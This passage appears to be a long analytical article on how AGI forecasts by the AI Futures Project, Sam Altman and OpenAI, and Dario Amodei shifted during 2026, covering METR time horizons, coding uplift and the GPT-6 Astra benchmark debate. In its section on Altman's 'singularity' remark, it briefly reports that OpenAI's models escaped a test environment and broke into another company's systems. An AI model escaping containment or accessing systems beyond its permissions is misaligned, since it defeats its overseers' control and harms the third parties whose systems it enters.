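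A like-for-like comparison gives a smaller change. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half years on the same assumption. Both men had changed their minds, since nine months without AGI would barely have moved either median when neither had expected AGI that soon.

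Kokotajlo and Lifland accept some of the blame, because they gave little prominence to their old medians and their new most likely year. They have since changed the website to use Kokotajlo's inputs by default, but the mistake has persisted. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. Neither year was his median at the relevant time, and 2034 is much closer to Lifland's. The reported move to a later year was also out of date by then, since both men had spent most of the year moving their forecasts earlier.

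### METR's time horizon

In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long experts take, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. That figure refers to the experts' working time, not the model's. METR also calculates a horizon at 80% reliability, which is much shorter.

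METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, though it had only six data points. Later models fit the faster trend. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

To get a date for the Automated Coder from this trend, a forecaster has to decide what horizon it would have. Nobody knows, and the AI Futures Project concedes that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. A programmer's job includes more than separate tasks with clear endings, however long the tasks are.

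Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon grows about a thousandfold in forty months. If the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the infinite series of doublings takes 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in the same period. Forecasters have data for only the first few doublings, when the two curves look almost the same.

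Measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about twenty times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's set. Its author had expected only a fourfold gap. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than METR's. The gap between the easily checked tasks and the companies' ordinary work is therefore forty to sixty times, or between five and six doublings, which is about two years of progress at four months per doubling.

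Small changes in the assumed pace of progress can produce surprisingly early dates. After Anthropic's Mythos model did unusually well, *Over eight months of progress in two* put a doubling time of one month into the AI Futures Model and left the other inputs unchanged. The result was AI able to automate all AI research in January or February 2027. At the same growth rate, AI would be completing tasks that take a human expert 300 years by the middle of that year. It is hard to say what such a task would be, or how METR could measure the time a human needs for it.

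### April 2026: earlier again

In April 2026 both forecasters moved their dates earlier, reversing their previous shift. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. Subtracting that from their January figures gives roughly mid 2029 for Kokotajlo and mid 2033 for Lifland.

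Most of the reasons concerned the time horizon. METR had released a new version of its measure, which showed a faster trend, and three newer models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up with it. Both men had assumed that the horizon would double every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now chose four months and Lifland four and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one.

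A simple calculation shows which of Kokotajlo's two changes mattered more. In early 2026 the best models could do tasks of about an hour with 80% reliability, and a working year is about 2,000 hours.

- With his old inputs, the horizon has to grow 6,000-fold. That takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at five and a half months each.
- With four-month doublings and the old requirement, the wait falls to 50 months.
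- With the lower requirement as well, the horizon has to grow only 2,000-fold, which takes 11 doublings, or 44 months.

The faster pace brings the date forward by nineteen months and the easier requirement by only six. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about eighteen months in total. The full model allows growth to speed up as AI helps with research, so its dates are already earlier and there is less time left to cut.

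Kokotajlo and Lifland also considered two less formal pieces of evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers they respect also kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI would automate AI research sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. They gave these predictions a little weight because, if nobody inside the companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. They also noted that many other researchers expect it to take longer.

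### August 2026: how much AI speeds up programmers

By August the authors wanted a method that did not depend on time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* relies mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. The authors assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

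Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The inputs are far from certain. The table below changes one at a time and leaves the others at Kokotajlo's values.

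| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

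All the alternative values come from the authors' discussion. The full AI Futures Model gives 32 as the uplift of an Automated Coder, and an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 gave 4 as the current figure. The two lowest values are the ends of the range in a February METR study. The date depends most on how much AI was speeding up programmers in August 2026, which nobody had measured well.

Each kind of evidence has its own bias. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now have several AI agents working on different tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task is a weaker measure of AI's help than it used to be. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

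The growth rate depends on the same surveys. Staff estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was better than Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Some of the apparent growth may come from a change of method, since the first figure was a median among thirty heavy users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey.

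The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The authors extend this relation and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

Using his own inputs, Kokotajlo got similar dates from the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It is only a modest reason, because he picked the inputs for all three methods while already expecting an Automated Coder around 2028. The authors say they tried not to look at the results first, but may still have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

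Their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder, including those of their co-author Brendan Halstead, were as follows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three nearly agree about how soon an Automated Coder could arrive, with 10% dates only five months apart, but they disagree far more about how long it could take. Kokotajlo thinks the wait is unlikely to last beyond early 2030, while Lifland gives a 10% chance that it lasts past 2070. Lifland worries about undiscovered errors in the model and a shortage of training data. Halstead also thought the model was too confident, and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

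One reader complained that Kokotajlo and Lifland had worked together for years without their AGI dates converging. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but argued that the gap matters less as both dates approach, because someone who expects AGI tomorrow should do much the same things as someone who expects it in ten days.

### Checking events against the story

Another way to estimate a date is to measure how fast events are following the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the things they could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, the scenario's twelve months from automated coding to superintelligence would take about eighteen, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August they put the pace at 70–90%. Kokotajlo calculated that a 75% pace would mean an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and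 a 60% pace one in early 2028.

These percentages average very different measures. One critic pointed out that, by the authors' own early estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction, and that they had lowered their estimate of uplift at the story's starting point, which makes progress since then look slower. Their least accurate prediction was of public attention to AI. One of them later wondered whether it belonged in the average, since public attention does not make AI improve faster.

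The scenario's non-numerical predictions have a mixed record. Its chapter for early 2026 is called "Coding Automation", which described those months well. In the next chapter, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, which the authors concede does not seem to have happened.

In August they also began to assume, for all their dates, that no political slowdown would delay AI. That assumption alone would make a date earlier if the forecaster had previously allowed for some regulation. They had not treated possible slowdowns consistently in their earlier dates, so nobody can say exactly how much of the change since January comes from the new assumption. The reasons they gave in April were all about technical progress, revenue and researchers' opinions, which suggests that the assumption explains little of it.

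### November 2026: back to 2027

The authors changed their forecast again less than three months later. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone falls between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had given this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

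The authors also gave TED-AI, their version of AGI, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author. A 65% chance puts the median in 2027, and a 35% chance puts it later. In January, Kokotajlo's median had been December 2030 and Lifland's January 2035.

Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then five days old. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7). In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They calculated that the speed-up put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*,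 though three months earlier they had thought events as a whole were running behind the scenario.

They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| What the authors extended | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
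| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date, partly because it lets AI speed up the research further. The date moves later if the authors also require the runs to match a much smaller speed-up in May 2026. They have no settled explanation of why their model failed to predict the acceleration. They also warned that they had written the update quickly and might have made mistakes.

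The METR findings are uncertain. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about fifteen employees, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI were responsible for 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, its contribution would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

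The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the main cause, but not growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In one model, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helped no more than before.

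Tadepalli also doubts Anthropic staff's claims, made in informal polls, that AI made them up to twelve times faster. He calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about trade-offs like this, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times. He expects the true figure to be only a little higher. Asking about trade-offs seems better than asking for a speed-up directly, because people can easily say "ten times faster" when they have just finished a task that went well.

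His other objection concerns the step from the Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. METR studied AI research, where many results are easy to check. To become better than top experts at everything else, AI may need data from fields where results are hard to check, and faster work at Anthropic is little evidence of how long that would take. If he is right, the November evidence supports an earlier date for automated research much more strongly than an earlier date for AGI.

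Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that people who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier.

On 27 November Kokotajlo discussed the question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarises Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027, but Kokotajlo's own words were more cautious. He called the full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and said it might take until 2028 or 2029. He put the chance that AI will be more capable than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%.

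Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can, and that today's weaknesses, such as needing far more examples than a person does, will disappear quickly once AI does the research. Erdil sees too little evidence for a feedback loop that strong, and his median for full automation is 2040.

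## Sam Altman and OpenAI

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and is its chief executive. Unlike Kokotajlo and Lifland, he has not published probabilities for different years. He has given dates in essays, interviews and livestreams, but he changes the milestone he is predicting almost as often as the date, so it is hard to tell how much his view has changed.

| When | Milestone | Altman's date | Wait |
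|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | AI that does almost everything | In the decades after 2031 | More than ten years |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly in "a few thousand days" | Roughly five to fourteen years |
| January 2025 | AGI | Probably by January 2029 | Up to four years |
| September 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | Very surprised if not by 2030 | Four to five years |
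| October 2025 | AI research intern | Plausible by September 2026 | Eleven months |
| October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Plausible by March 2028 | Two years and five months |
| Early 2026 | More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | Could happen by the end of 2028 | Under three years |
| August 2026 | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | Expected by the end of 2026 | Four months |

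Only two of these dates are explicitly for AGI, and they don't conflict. Someone who already expected AGI in late 2026 could truthfully have said in January 2025 that it would probably arrive by early 2029. Altman may have grown more optimistic between the two statements, but they aren't enough to show that he did.

### From decades to one presidential term

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed taxing companies and land so that everyone would share the wealth AI created. He expected programs to read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries, in the decades after that. He gave no date for AGI itself.

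The five-year forecast was about right. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that about 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. The forecast about discovery now looks too cautious. That same month OpenAI disclosed an internal model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, at least five years earlier than Altman had forecast such work.

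Altman wrote in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" but might take longer. Two thousand days from the essay's publication is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032, and five thousand is June 2038. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that superintelligence might be less than a decade away.

In December 2024 Altman said at the New York Times DealBook Summit that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would matter much less. He expected the world to carry on mostly as before, with a long stretch between AGI and superintelligence. Heath, reporting for The Verge, saw this as an attempt to lower expectations, since OpenAI had written less than two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity". Altman's description also makes AGI easier to reach. AGI in his sense could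 arrive without most people noticing, so his dates for it are not comparable with Cotra's for transformative AI.

A month later he told Bloomberg Businessweek that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. This was his clearest AGI forecast up to then because he named the milestone, gave a deadline and, by saying "probably", put the chance above half.

### Did Altman predict AGI in 2025?

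The common belief that Altman predicted AGI for 2025 seems to come from two statements, neither of which supports it. The claim was still appearing in articles about OpenAI in December 2025.

The first comes from a November 2024 interview with Garry Tan of Y Combinator. Tan asked what Altman was excited about in 2025, and Altman first answered "AGI", then said he was expecting a child and was more excited about that. His first answer can be read as a forecast, but it sounds more like he was naming what was on his mind, perhaps as a joke. Earlier in the interview, he had said that OpenAI basically knew how to get to AGI but still had a huge amount of work to do.

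The second is *Reflections*, a January 2025 post on Altman's blog. In it he said he was confident that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Fortune, 2025). He gave a date only for AI agents, the first of which he wrote might "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce, as Futurism correctly reported at the time. Combining the two statements wrongly suggests that he predicted AGI in 2025. Rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI were also spreading, because some fans took employees' teasers about new models as hints. Altman replied later that month that OpenAI had not built AGI and was not about to deploy it, and told people to cut their expectations "100x".

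The forecast about agents came true slowly even at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher there used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, median use had risen to more than $600 of computing a day.

### A research intern by 2026 and a researcher by 2028

In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models that could do things people cannot. Fortune (2025) called this his boldest prediction yet of when AI would surpass human intelligence. "Very surprised" suggests a chance of perhaps 90%. But doing things people cannot is a weak milestone, since chess programs have long played better than any person, and Altman acknowledged in the same interview that AI might still fail at things people find easy.

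OpenAI's next dates were easier to check. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as saying on a livestream in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information attributed the same dates to Pachocki, as a prediction of what OpenAI expected. Altman also described them as internal goals that the company might totally fail to meet. The two dates were therefore presented as a possibility, an expectation and a goal, none of which is quite a median forecast.

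On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. By a research intern, OpenAI meant AI that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including work that would take an experienced researcher a few days. Its agents were by then doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total.

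Success rates are better evidence, and OpenAI found that they rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition. Each researcher was also running more experiments, though OpenAI notes that they had far more computing power. The declaration seems fair under OpenAI's definition, since interns also need supervision, but OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and did the measuring itself.

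OpenAI still aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. The system would work under human supervision, a less ambitious goal than the Superhuman AI Researcher that *AI 2027* now forecasts for 2027. OpenAI's public target is therefore now the more cautious of the two, but this may be only because *AI 2027* updates its forecasts more often. OpenAI has not revised its target since setting it in October 2025.

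OpenAI's leaders have attached conditions to going faster. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. Pachocki also thinks the best argument for quickly training smarter models is that people will need them for defence, and Kahn thinks OpenAI has not resolved the tension between these views. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that by late November Altman and Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase. If companies adopted such limits, superintelligence could arrive later than "a few thousand days" even if the technical forecasts were right.

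Partial restrictions may delay progress less than they appear to. In August OpenAI restricted its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra to more secure systems, after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used to train Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but researchers increased the computing power for other models enough to offset about 85% of the drop.

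### The year-end prediction

Early in 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, in an exchange quoted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI would still require many medium-sized breakthroughs. The correction matters more than the claim because those breakthroughs could take a year or ten.

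That year he also suggested that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than everything outside them, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*. This claim is about total capacity, so a large enough number of mediocre systems might satisfy it without any of them being AGI. It is also not clear how anyone would calculate the total.

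On a podcast released on 25 July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The word usually means the point at which technology advances too fast for people to foresee or control. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. Fortune (2026) thought it was easy to see why he might have a point, because days before the podcast came out, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Altman's later statements don't support ABC's reading. In November he said that OpenAI used its AI to speed up work on new models, but that it had "absolutely not" let AI design and improve its successors without human supervision.

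Altman gave his firmest AGI date in August 2026. He told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system that it would call AGI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. He based this partly on Astra's ability to produce new knowledge. TIME's reporters watched a demonstration in which sixteen AI agents worked together on a research-level mathematics problem.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the company about 80% of the way to AGI. *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reported that figure together with the year-end date. Brockman had used the same number earlier in the year, during Musk's court battle with Altman over OpenAI, explaining that the models were clever but "not fully connected to the world" (*Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*). The percentage is a poor guide to timing, because the last fifth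 could take longer than the first four if it consists of the breakthroughs Altman described to Forbes.

Unusually, OpenAI decides whether Altman's prediction comes true, because the prediction requires only an internal system that OpenAI would call AGI. The company also has reasons to call a system AGI. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, and 凤凰网's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese report, argues that Altman needs to invoke AGI before the sale. Information Age reports that at around the same time, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast and said that declaring it would have no significance. He also said on the podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

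By early December Altman had not declared the prediction met. A clip that spread in November seemed to show him doing so, but 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026) explains that it left out the context. An interviewer had asked whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and Altman answered that, as with AGI, nobody could draw a clear line between having it and not having it. On 2 December, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported his view that OpenAI's next class of models would be smarter than anything else humanity knows of. Such models would exceed AGI by most definitions, but he did not use the term.

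### The Charter and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Fortune (2026) describes this definition as covering *all* such work rather than most, which would be far harder to satisfy. OpenAI has also described AGI more loosely, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

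Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objects to both versions. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the same machine could be AGI in one economy and not in another. "Generally smarter than humans" does not specify which humans, at which tasks, or with what tools. These are good objections to the Charter as a scientific definition, but companies were still able to base a contract on it.

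Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology. The licence covered only what OpenAI built before AGI, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had arrived. That decision could have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable products of its investment. The partners later added a financial test, which accountants can check but which has little to do with intelligence. Documents that journalists described in December 2024 tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit.

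In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models that came after AGI. A later revision, in place by September 2026, removed AGI as a trigger in the agreement. For several years before that, OpenAI executives had reason to be cautious about announcing AGI, because an announcement would have had legal consequences and Microsoft had strong reasons to dispute it.

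### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman said that people might look back on this period, and perhaps on this model, as the arrival of AGI. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying "I do think we're there", which he gave as a personal view, leaving others to decide for themselves. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean a marketing term.

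He was less definite in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch. He said that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He added that OpenAI's founders had once imagined a moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not happened that way.

Brockman's statements over the year are more consistent than they first seem. In the spring he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models were going to reach AGI. During the court case he said that these models lacked a connection to the world. Astra's main advance was using a computer as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Earlier agents needed engineers to write a separate connector for each program. Brockman describes Astra's ability as almost a universal connector, so by his own account Astra supplied much of the missing 20%.

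Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and posted on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". On an earnings call in late August, he had said that AGI existed "for many tasks" and that there was little point in arguing about it while the industry could not agree on what intelligence was. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to the post within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Huang also had a financial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips and Nvidia is its preferred supplier. Marc Andreessen, another outsider, had already made the same claim.

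### Testing the claim

The clearest attempt to check these statements is *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the launch by the AGI Society, which runs the main academic conference on AGI. It notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It therefore compares Astra with the many proposed tests.

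Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It did less well on benchmarks closer to paid work, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't measure the share of the economy's work that Astra can do, and the benchmarks' makers choose difficult tasks. Still, if the claim that Astra is AGI rests on its ability to use a computer, failing more than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks weakens that claim.

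Astra's most famous result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Brockman announced that Astra had saturated the test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse its earlier work. The gap between the scores depends heavily on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allow.

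| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When its reasoning is preserved, Astra solves nearly everything even on the lowest settings. This suggests that it fails in the standard harness mostly because it loses track of what it has worked out, not because it can't work it out. Changes to the setup had raised other models' scores before. In July OpenAI described how two settings had tripled an earlier model's score, and in August Nvidia raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% by adding a lasting memory and a supervisor that intervened when the model got stuck in a loop. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objected that Nvidia's result came from the public demonstration games and so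 did not count as a benchmark score.

The right score depends on the comparison. People remember their own thinking between moves, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. With it, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other because it treats them all the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model scored on the standard harness. The proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement.

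Neither score shows that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve these games in the standard harness, which Astra did not do. When it launched the test, it also warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life. If saturating ARC-AGI-3 were enough, three companies would have built AGI within eleven weeks, since by mid-November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 99%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 98% and GPT-6.2 100%.

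Other proposed tests are less settled. The AGI Society could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace test, in which it has to create something its designers cannot explain. Several other tests need a body, such as Steve Wozniak's, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't settle the matter for Astra either. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof and Astra then formalised and verified it, and the society warns against crediting one system with the abilities of several. The proof is much better evidence for Altman's year-end prediction, which concerned an internal system.

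The critics have also set high bars. Marcus refers to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed, and would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Forrester replies that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, and that independent experts keep raising the threshold for AGI. That complaint has some merit. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that Astra would surely fail at some trivial thing an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but a system could fail at many such things and still outperform people at most paid work.

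The Charter is therefore a reasonable test to hold OpenAI to, and its hardest requirement for Astra to meet is being "highly autonomous". Three days after the launch, OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its agents did. Those figures are mostly for models its researchers used before Astra's release. No comparable figures yet show Astra working without supervision across most kinds of paid work, much of which is physical.

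## Dario Amodei and Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Since October 2024 he has given most of his dates for one milestone, powerful AI, which makes his record easier to follow than Altman's. He usually says "could" or "possibly", and he didn't give anything close to a median until February 2026.

| When | Milestone | Amodei's claim | Dates it implies |
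|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Resembles a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Could take two or three years | August 2025 to August 2026 |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | Possibly as early as 2026, or much later | 2026 or after |
| November 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 or 2027 if the trend continues | 2026 to 2027 |
| January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost everything | Two or three years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
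| February 2025 | Powerful AI | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | 2026 to 2030 |
| March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Three to six months | June to September 2025 |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI | Could be one to two years away, or considerably more | January 2027 or after |
| February 2026 | Powerful AI | About 50% within one to three years, 90–95% within ten | Early 2027 to early 2029; early 2036 |
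| June 2026 | Powerful AI | Likely if scaling laws hold for a year or two longer | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

### What counts as powerful AI

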